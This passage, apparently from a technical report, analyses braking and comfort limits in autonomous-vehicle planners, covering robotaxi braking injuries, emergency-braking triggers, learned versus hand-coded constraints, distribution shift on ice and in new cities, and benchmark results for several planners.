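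BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who was injured and unable to work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked for no explained reason. Hard braking also had no clear cause in at least two other Waymo cases. Zoox drivers reported repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that was not there.

Hard braking can cause injury even when the hazard is real. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a Waymo test driver who needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. That stop may have been the right way to protect the children, even though it injured the driver. Other abrupt stops were unrelated to hazards on the road. One Zoox employee said the whole system sometimes shut down and braked extremely hard, even at high speed.

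Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven. Zoox says it fixed the defect behind the 2025 recall, but its test drivers told TechCrunch the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

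The published accounts do not show whether a learned or a hand-coded component caused each event. A network may have detected an obstacle that did not exist, or a hand-written rule may have triggered too strong a response to a correct detection. The accounts also give no decelerations, so they cannot provide the injury threshold missing from the tolerance experiments. They do not show how often passengers get hurt either, because OSHA's records cover employees.

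### Separate limits for normal and emergency driving

The simplest way to serve both aims is to give the car two sets of limits. In normal driving it might brake at up to 2 m/s², and in an emergency at up to 8 m/s² with a jerk of 20 m/s³. A natural trigger is the deceleration needed to stop in time,

speed² / (2 × distance).

A car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. That exceeds the normal limit, so the car switches to the emergency limits. These allow harder braking, but if the car brakes at only the 2.4 m/s² it needs, the passengers will hardly notice the switch.

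Uber's software had a trigger of this kind, but it responded by withholding the brakes. The trigger also depended on predictions that came too late. An independent system such as Volvo's emergency braking can catch hazards that the main software misses, but it adds its own false alarms. Engineers must also decide, as Uber and Volvo did after the crash, which system takes priority when the two systems' commands conflict.

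A false trigger is most dangerous for the people behind. The table shows the gap the following driver needs to avoid a collision if they are also travelling at 50 km/h, react after 1.5 seconds and brake at 6 m/s².

| What the automated car does | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop | 25 |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to a stop | 7 |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, then releases | 6 |

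The software should keep checking the hazard after it starts to brake, and release the brakes soon after it recognises a false alarm. Occupants still feel the full jolt, which could throw down someone standing in a shuttle. For vehicles with standing passengers, driving more slowly is safer than allowing much harder braking in emergencies. A shuttle with 15 metres of clear road and a braking limit of 1 m/s² can stop in time if it stays below 20 km/h.

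The trigger should also distinguish hazards from faults. When a computer fails on an open road, nothing ahead requires braking at 8 m/s², so the car can stop under a gentler limit. The 4 m/s² threshold in the draft UN rules concerns such stops.

### Ranked rules

A second design compares plans by one rule at a time, in order of importance. The planner first keeps the plans that best avoid collisions. Among those, it keeps the ones that do best on the next rule, such as staying on the road. It considers comfort only when plans tie on every more important rule, so comfort can never outweigh collision avoidance, however the engineers set the weights. The widely separated slack penalties described in the previous section can approximate this ranking.

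The definition of the top rule matters a great deal. This example compares three braking rates at 50 km/h, ignoring jerk for simplicity.

| Braking (m/s²) | Pedestrian 20 m ahead | Pedestrian 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | hits at 38 km/h | hits at 45 km/h |
| 6 | stops | hits at 31 km/h |
| 8 | stops | hits at 21 km/h |

With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the planner rejects the gentlest plan and brakes at 6 m/s², the more comfortable of the two plans that avoid a collision. With the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, every plan ends in a collision. If the top rule covers only whether a collision happens, the three plans are tied, so the planner chooses by comfort and brakes at 2 m/s². Uber's car did much the same by design. If the rule compares impact speeds instead, the planner brakes at 8 m/s².

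The top rule also has to count collisions from behind. Otherwise the planner would not account for the risk of stopping hard in front of a motorcyclist.

A strict ranking also causes problems when collisions are uncertain. If one plan has a collision probability of 0.0010 and another 0.0011, the ranking favors the first, even if it involves an emergency stop. Braking nearly always lowers some small risk of hitting something ahead, so the car would keep braking for negligible risks. Engineers can avoid this by treating all probabilities below some threshold as equal, but that threshold then becomes the trigger for hard braking. If the estimated probability fluctuates around it, the car may brake, release and brake again.

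Ranking comfort above progress stops the car from braking hard just to catch a turn, which a weighted cost may allow. But a planner that always maximised comfort first would never set off, because standing still is the most comfortable plan. The planner therefore has to treat comfort as a limit and, among the plans that stay within it, choose the one that makes the most progress.

### Graded braking when detection is uncertain

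A car can also brake moderately while it checks whether a hazard is real. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h when its sensors detect a possible pedestrian 25 metres ahead, and the software needs one second to determine whether one is there. In this example, full braking slows the car at 8 m/s², and the jerk limit is 20 m/s³.

| Response during the first second | Stopping distance if the pedestrian is real (m) | Speed lost if the alarm is false (km/h) |
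|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 15 | 23 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 21 | 10 |
| No braking | 29 | 0 |

Braking at 3 m/s² gives the software the second it needs and still stops the car in time. If the alarm is false, the occupants feel only a firm push against their belts. Waiting without braking, as Uber's car did, leads to a collision. If the pedestrian were only 18 metres ahead, only full braking would avoid a collision, so how hard the car should brake depends on distance as well as certainty.

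The trigger here can be a comparison of expected harm: brake hard if

probability that the hazard is real × harm of hitting it > probability that it is false × harm of the unnecessary stop.

If a collision would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary hard stop, the car should brake hard whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 1 per cent. In that case, the great majority of its hard stops could be false alarms. Milder braking does less harm when the alarm is false, so the car can use it at even lower probabilities. The calculation only works if the software's probabilities are accurate and the harm of an unnecessary stop includes the danger to traffic behind.

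Graded braking might have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's software began switching between classifications 3.8 seconds before impact. If the car had braked at 2 m/s² from then on, it would have been travelling at about 53 km/h when the software detected the danger, about 27 metres from the point of impact. It could then have stopped in about 21 metres, even within Uber's original limits, if it did not delay braking by another second. However, a car that slows for every object its software cannot classify would slow down often, annoying passengers and following drivers.

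Volvo's emergency system grades its response differently, warning the driver before it brakes. In the Tempe simulation, it would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. A false warning doesn't disturb anyone behind the car, but a warning is useless in a robotaxi without a driver.

### What demonstrations can teach about emergencies

Recorded driving contains very few emergencies. Suppose drivers brake harder than 6 m/s² once in 1,000 hours. The 556 hours used to train DriveIRL would have a 57 per cent chance of containing no such stop, and nuPlan's 1,300 hours would contain one or two, each lasting a few seconds. A network that minimises its average error gains almost nothing by learning to handle them. Repeating these few stops in training mainly teaches the network those particular scenes.

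Constraint inference has the same gap. A planner that enforces a limit learned from ordinary driving as a hard rule may hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. The upper limit for emergencies should instead come from the physical limits of the tyres, the brakes and the occupants' bodies.

More recordings of emergencies would help only up to a point, because people often react late. If Waymo's model is right, a policy that perfectly copied an attentive driver would have hit the pedestrian at 14 mph.

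Demonstrations are more useful for learning how to drive before an emergency. Careful drivers slow down beside parked vans and near schools, so they can stop more gently if someone steps out. Ordinary recordings also contain many things that drivers are right not to brake for, such as a cyclist waiting beside the road or a motorcycle coming up from behind. A policy can learn from these examples which apparent hazards are harmless, and that would address the kind of mistake that led to the Zoox recall. Learning this way is not always safe, though, because a driver who didn't brake may not have seen the hazard.

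Emergencies have to come from simulation or a test track. A policy can safely go through millions of simulated crashes, but it may learn physically impossible manoeuvres, like the unlimited policies in the previous section. Track tests are slower but use real brakes and tyres. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the Tempe crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle in front of a standard Volvo XC90. The NTSB reports that with Volvo's emergency braking, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

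## Learned and hand-coded limits when conditions change

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies and may contain little driving on snow, in a heavier vehicle, in an unfamiliar city or with passengers standing. A difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. Hand-coded limits can also fail when conditions change, because engineers choose a number with a certain road, vehicle and passenger in mind.

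### Slippery roads

The largest combined acceleration that tyres can provide is

friction coefficient × gravity.

With a friction coefficient of 0.2, roughly that of an icy road, the tyres can brake or corner at no more than 1.96 m/s². A cap of 3 m/s² then no longer protects anyone, because the tyres slide before the car reaches it. A planner that relies on braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h starts to brake 32 metres before a stop line, but on this road the car needs 49 metres, so it crosses the line at 29 km/h. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the same cap allows 12.2 m/s. At that speed, the tightest curve the car can follow has a radius of about 77 metres, so it slides towards the outside of the bend.

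A cost function learned on dry roads has the same problem. Even the gentle stop at the red light peaks at 2 m/s², slightly more than these tyres can deliver. The planner can correct for this if its vehicle model includes the current friction, since it will then choose the lowest-cost stop that is physically possible. An inferred constraint fails similarly, because it allows whatever drivers did on dry asphalt.

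Adding winter recordings helps only if the method distinguishes them from the rest. Liu and colleagues list weather among the factors that affect drivers' unstated speed limits and following distances. Suppose 5 per cent of a dataset comes from snowy roads, where nobody brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². A limit set at the 99th percentile of the whole dataset is then the 98.95th percentile of the dry part, so the snowy recordings barely change it. If inverse reinforcement learning ignores friction, it attributes gentle braking on snow to a stronger dislike of discomfort, which makes the car too cautious on dry roads.

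These failures follow from tyre physics and from how the methods work, rather than from tests of planners on ice.

### A constraint that includes the demonstrator's brakes

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical result about inferred constraints that is relevant to a change of vehicle. It distinguishes two sets of states, where a state might be a car's position, speed and heading. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is inevitable, such as heading towards the tree at 50 km/h from two metres away.

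A driver who never fails never enters either set, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the tube:

1. The algorithm first trains a policy that pursues the driver's goal without any constraint. This policy varies its behaviour enough to visit every state at least occasionally.
2. The driver visits every state outside the tube and none inside it.
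3. A perfect classifier that separates the policy's states from the driver's therefore marks exactly the tube as forbidden.

The tube depends on what the vehicle can do. Suppose a driver accepts at most 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which limits speed to 12.2 m/s on a bend with a 50-metre radius. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can be travelling at up to 21.7 m/s 20 metres before the bend and still slow down in time. A loaded van that can brake at only 5 m/s² must be below 18.7 m/s at the same point. At 20 m/s the van satisfies the constraint learned from the car, but even under full braking it enters the bend at 14.1 m/s, with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s².

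Whether this happens depends on how the van uses the constraint. A planner that simulates the van's own braking through the bend will detect the problem, because the learned constraint also forbids 14.1 m/s inside the bend, but a check of only the present state will detect it too late. Conversely, a constraint learned from the van makes the car slow down earlier than it needs to.

Qadri and colleagues analyse policies that always respect the constraint, so the transfer errors they find are all excess caution. They expect such errors when a constraint moves from a sluggish vehicle to a more agile one, or from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one. The second prediction fails if the moderately agile vehicle can do everything the sluggish one can. Any manoeuvre that keeps the sluggish vehicle safe would then keep the moderately agile one safe too, so the sluggish vehicle would never pass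 through the moderately agile vehicle's tube.

The main result was tested with a simulated car that steered around a circular obstacle from about 200 combinations of start and goal. The car had two versions, one of which could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The learned forbidden region was larger for the less agile version and resembled the tube computed by a numerical solver. The experiment supports the claim that the constraint depends on the vehicle, but it did not involve comfort, and the conclusions about transfer are theoretical. Friction also affects the tube, so a constraint learned on dry roads reflects dry-road braking.

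As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. Another option is to learn the constraint on quantities that do not depend on the vehicle. A limit on lateral acceleration inside the bend is the same for the car and the van, and each vehicle's planner can compute its own approach speed. A fixed, hand-coded limit has the same advantage, although the van may need a larger margin if it responds to commands more slowly.

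Learned rewards should transfer better than learned policies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in how the vehicle responds can make a policy unusable, while the reward still describes what the driver wanted. But this assumes that the algorithm had a model of what the original vehicle could do. Without one, it may treat slow acceleration caused by a weak engine as the driver's preference.

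The closest measurement comes from tests of whole planners. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) added random errors to a simulated car's acceleration and steering commands. The errors were either independent at every step or persisted for about half a second, as a gust of crosswind might. At the highest setting, the persistent errors lowered scores more than the independent ones, even though the persistent acceleration errors were typically half as large (0.75 against 1.5 m/s²). With persistent errors, the overall nuPlan score fell from 93.9 to 87.1 for CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, from 92.8 to 70.5 for the rule-based PDM-Closed, and from 89.9 to 52.9 for Diffusion Planner, which was trained by imitation. A heavier vehicle would produce systematic errors instead of random ones, and the published results under noise do not separate comfort from the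 rest of the score.

### Unfamiliar cities

Canevaro and colleagues also tested planners built for nuPlan, without retuning them, in 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. The scenarios came from drone recordings with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan contains. In the results shown in the table, other road users repeated their recorded movements. PlanTF learned by imitation, and PLUTO adds rule-based processing to an imitation-trained network.

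| Driver | Comfort | Progress compared with the human | Overall score | Overall score in nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 90.8 | 99.1 | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 84.3 |
| CaRL | 77.7 | 83.3 | 72.6 | 93.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 72.2 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 92.8 |
| PLUTO | 69.9 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 92.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 61.9 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 89.9 |

PlanTF had the highest comfort score of the planners, but it covered little more than a third of the human's distance, and a car that moves so little can easily score well on comfort. CaRL scored nearly as high and made more than twice as much progress as PlanTF.

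The comfort scores are low even though Canevaro and colleagues loosened nuPlan's fixed thresholds. They raised the comfort limits by roughly half or more, to 6 m/s² for braking, 4 m/s² for speeding up and 6 m/s³ for longitudinal jerk. They also relaxed several safety thresholds, because under the original rules the human drivers' overall score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because of false safety violations. Still, about 9 per cent of the human drives failed the looser comfort test, compared with about 1 per cent under the stricter limits in nuPlan.

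The recordings differ in more than location, so they don't establish that people drive more roughly in these cities. Canevaro and colleagues increased the drone data from 12.5 to 20 readings per second by drawing straight lines between positions, which makes speed jump at the recorded points and may add false acceleration and jerk. The drone also recorded whichever drivers passed under it, whereas nuPlan's data came from sensor-equipped cars.

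PDM-Closed shows that a hand-coded comfort rule does not guarantee comfort in a new place. The planner uses comfort as a criterion when choosing a trajectory, but it failed the looser comfort test in 28 per cent of scenarios. It makes an emergency stop whenever it predicts a collision within two seconds. Frequent stops for pedestrians could explain many of the failures, though the results do not list their causes.

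Comfort scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. PLUTO's score rose from 69.9 to 83.2, the highest of any planner, when other vehicles reacted to the car instead of replaying a recording. Replayed vehicles never make room, so the car may have to brake harder than it would in real traffic.

Retraining for a new place can improve comfort or harm it. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) moved a planner trained in four areas to three unfamiliar maps in Japan. They retrained it on 20 scenes from one of the new maps, mixed with 200 scenes from the original areas, using a reward that included comfort. The planner's 95th-percentile jerk fell by 26 per cent, while lateral acceleration hardly changed. Another way of training on the same 20 scenes kept the planned path closer to the initial lane but produced 27 per cent more jerk than the mixed training. Both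 results come from planned trajectories that no car drove.

In a separate test on nuPlan, further training on three cities reduced the planner's sideways deviation in Singapore, the fourth city, by 35 per cent. But its closed-loop driving score there fell from 0.858 to 0.598. An improvement in planned paths is therefore weak evidence of better driving.

Li and colleagues also drove a real car with an earlier version of the planner, which broke their comfort limits 47.7 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent for a human driver. The course was in one of the planner's training areas, so a change of location does not explain the gap. The human driver's rate suggests that the limits were too strict or the measurements too noisy.

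Other tests of transfer do not settle the question for comfort:

- *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh with a single reward function. The adapted policies did much better than the original in a comparison of success and realism.
- *V-Max* (2025) reports that policies trained on Waymo's data did worse on nuPlan's, and the reverse, while training on both helped. Its reward that explicitly included comfort produced the lowest comfort score, probably because the reward for speed was stronger.
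- *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) tested costs learned at a roundabout on other merging layouts. The average position error rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres without interacting traffic, but only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres with it.

The last result is the most direct evidence that a learned cost can carry over to a new road layout, but a path within centimetres of the driver's can still be jerky. The evidence for inferred constraints is even weaker, because Geng and colleagues' finding of zero violations on new datasets does not show that the constraint was correct.

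### Passengers unlike the driver

A policy that observes only the road drives the same way whether the vehicle is empty or full of standing passengers. It learned from recorded driving by someone who was seated, facing forward and holding a steering wheel.

Zoox's robotaxi has two benches that face each other, according to Fortune's *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024). When the vehicle brakes, rear-facing passengers feel what forward-facing passengers feel when it accelerates. A learned cost or fixed profile that allows harder braking than accelerating is therefore backwards for the rear-facing passengers. The simplest solution is to use the lower limit for both braking and accelerating, which on the Delft scale reduces the higher limit only slightly, from 1.23 m/s² to 1.13 m/s².

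Standing makes a much larger difference. Hirshfeld's volunteers, standing unsupported and facing backward, lost their balance at less than half the 99th-percentile acceleration of everyday driving. Learned costs and inferred constraints are not based on any data about standing passengers. A fixed limit copied from a car is also too high, but engineers can replace it once they know that people will stand. With Browning's recommended limit of 0.54 m/s² for the general public, a shuttle needs 29 metres to stop from 20 km/h, instead of 8 metres at 2 m/s², so it has to drive more slowly wherever its sensors cannot see that far.

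Recorded drivers also do not represent children or people too frail to drive. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a reward fitted to one driver matched that driver's path significantly better than a shared reward did. A personal reward cannot be learned this way for people who do not drive, because they have no recordings, so the car would have to rely on their feedback or on experiments with similar people.

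The balance and comfort experiments measured differences between passengers. The effect of these differences on learned limits is an inference, because the experiments did not involve driving policies.

### Rule-based planners against learned ones

There is more evidence on whether hand-written or learned planners handle unusual situations better. This evidence comes from tests of whole planners, including how they choose lanes and predict traffic, so it is only indirectly relevant to comfort limits.

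In 2023, rule-based planners were clearly ahead of learned ones. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that even the Intelligent Driver Model, then more than twenty years old, scored 77, compared with 72 for the best learned planner they tested. PDM-Closed, another rule-based planner, scored 92. They did not test the planners in unseen towns or on new types of scenario.

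They also lowered the formula's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s². Its predictions then resembled the human paths more closely, but the car drove worse, with the closed-loop score falling from 77 to 54.

Later contests switched to rare or difficult scenes. The table gives the best score, out of 100, for each kind of planner. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Rule-based | Learned | Combined |
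|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuPlan scenes, 2023 | 92 (PDM-Closed) | 72 (PlanCNN) | 92 (PDM-Hybrid) |
| Hard nuPlan scenes with learned traffic, 2025 | 67 (PDM-Closed) | 76 (Diffusion Planner) | 67 (PDM-Hybrid) |
| interPlan, 2026 | 72 (RAD) | 40 (LAD) | 74 (RAD-LAD) |
| Pedestrians and other agents with unusual intentions, 2026 | 64 (PDM-Closed) | 38 (PlanTF) | 65 (PDM-Hybrid) |
| German cities and San Francisco, 2026 | 48 (PDM-Closed) | 73 (CaRL) | 37 (PLUTO) |

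The second row comes from *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the simulator's formula-driven traffic with vehicles controlled by a network trained on human driving. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 69 to 76. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed still scored slightly higher, at 91 to 88. The more realistic traffic may well reveal a real weakness of the rules, but the learned planners may also benefit from traffic that behaves like their training data.

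The choice of hard scenes also affects the results. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD* that the developers of this test set selected scenes in which PDM-Closed fails. Many of these failures occur because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. RAD, the rule-based planner built by Ghosh and colleagues, can change lanes and updates its possible routes at every step. It scored 81 on the hard scenes with the original traffic, compared with 71 for LAD, their learned planner based on a language model.

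*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a benchmark that adds construction zones, jaywalkers and accident sites to nuPlan recordings. RAD's lead was larger on interPlan, where it scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42, so a missing manoeuvre caused much of the apparent general weakness of rules.

For the fourth row, *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control people and vehicles with particular intentions, such as picking up an object or getting into a car. Diffusion Planner made the most progress of any planner, but its safety score was low and its overall score was only 37. The overall score covers progress, collisions and staying on the road, but not comfort.

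Hand-written planners are therefore not always more fragile than learned ones. They often fail when a scene requires a manoeuvre that engineers left out, and adding it can help a great deal. Imitation-trained planners did poorly in several of the tests with unfamiliar scenes, while CaRL, which was trained on rewards, performed best in new cities. None of these results shows whether a learned jerk limit would suit passengers better than a fixed one.

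### Combining the two

Several designs keep learned behaviour within hand-written bounds. Geng and colleagues set limits by hand on speed, acceleration and the distance to the vehicle ahead, which must be at least 10 metres. These limits stay in force even if the learned constraint allows too much, but they can become unsuitable when conditions change. The speed limit of 50 km/h makes sense at urban junctions but would prevent normal driving on a motorway, and the tyres can reach the acceleration limit of 5 m/s² only if the friction coefficient is above 0.5.

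Li and colleagues put a separate gate after their learned planner to reject trajectories that break fixed limits on sideways deviation, braking distance or progress. They measured deviation before the gate, so those results do not show how much the gate helps.

Another approach is to switch between planners. *SAH-Drive* (2025) combines PDM-Closed with PLUTO and raises PLUTO's score on hard scenes with reactive traffic from 60 to 81. The combined planner can use its learned part to get past an obstruction that PDM-Closed would wait behind. Switching does not in itself limit jerk, and a sudden change of plan could produce a jolt.

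For slippery roads, the outer bound can depend on estimated friction:

acceleration limit = the smaller of the comfort limit and (share × estimated friction × gravity).

The share leaves some grip in reserve. The table uses a comfort limit of 3 m/s² and a share of 0.7.

| Friction coefficient | Most the tyres can provide (m/s²) | Limit (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
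| 1.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 70 |

The lower limit is safe only if the car also slows down. To stop within 32 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.2, it must drive at no more than 34 km/h. In an emergency, the car should use all the available grip, including the reserve.

The friction estimate has to be accurate. If the software assumes a coefficient of 0.3 when the true value is 0.2, it allows an acceleration of 2.1 m/s², more than the tyres can provide. Friction is hard to estimate during gentle driving because tyres behave similarly on ice and dry asphalt until they are close to sliding. Cameras, temperature readings and reports from other cars can indicate ice earlier. When these sources disagree, the software should assume low friction.

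The same formula can include a limit for the passengers on board, so that the strictest of the three applies. The car would then use a learned cost to choose among the trajectories within that limit. This protects standing passengers even if the cost was learned from seated drivers, provided that the car detects or is told that someone is standing.

| Change | Learned cost | Inferred constraint | Fixed number | Evidence |
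|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery road | Plans dry-road braking unless the planner knows the friction | Allows accelerations that were possible only on dry roads | Stops protecting once it exceeds the available grip | Strong for tyre physics; effects on planners argued |
| Different vehicle | Can carry over if the planner models the new vehicle | Includes the old vehicle's abilities; may be too strict or warn too late | Carries over, but may need a margin for slower response | Proof and a small simulation for inferred constraints; otherwise argued |
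| New city | Path errors grow slightly or several times over | May forbid normal local driving or allow too much | May count normal local driving as uncomfortable | Moderate for whole planners in simulation; weak for comfort limits |
| Rear-facing seats | Applies the driver's preferences in the wrong direction | Same | Same if braking and accelerating limits differ | Small, conflicting experiments on people |
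| Standing passengers | Has no data on balance | Has no data on balance | Too high if copied from a car, but easy to replace | Fairly strong for human balance; effects on policies argued |
| Children and frail passengers | Reflects people who drive | Reflects people who drive | Depends on whom the engineers considered | Limited experiments on people; effects on policies argued |
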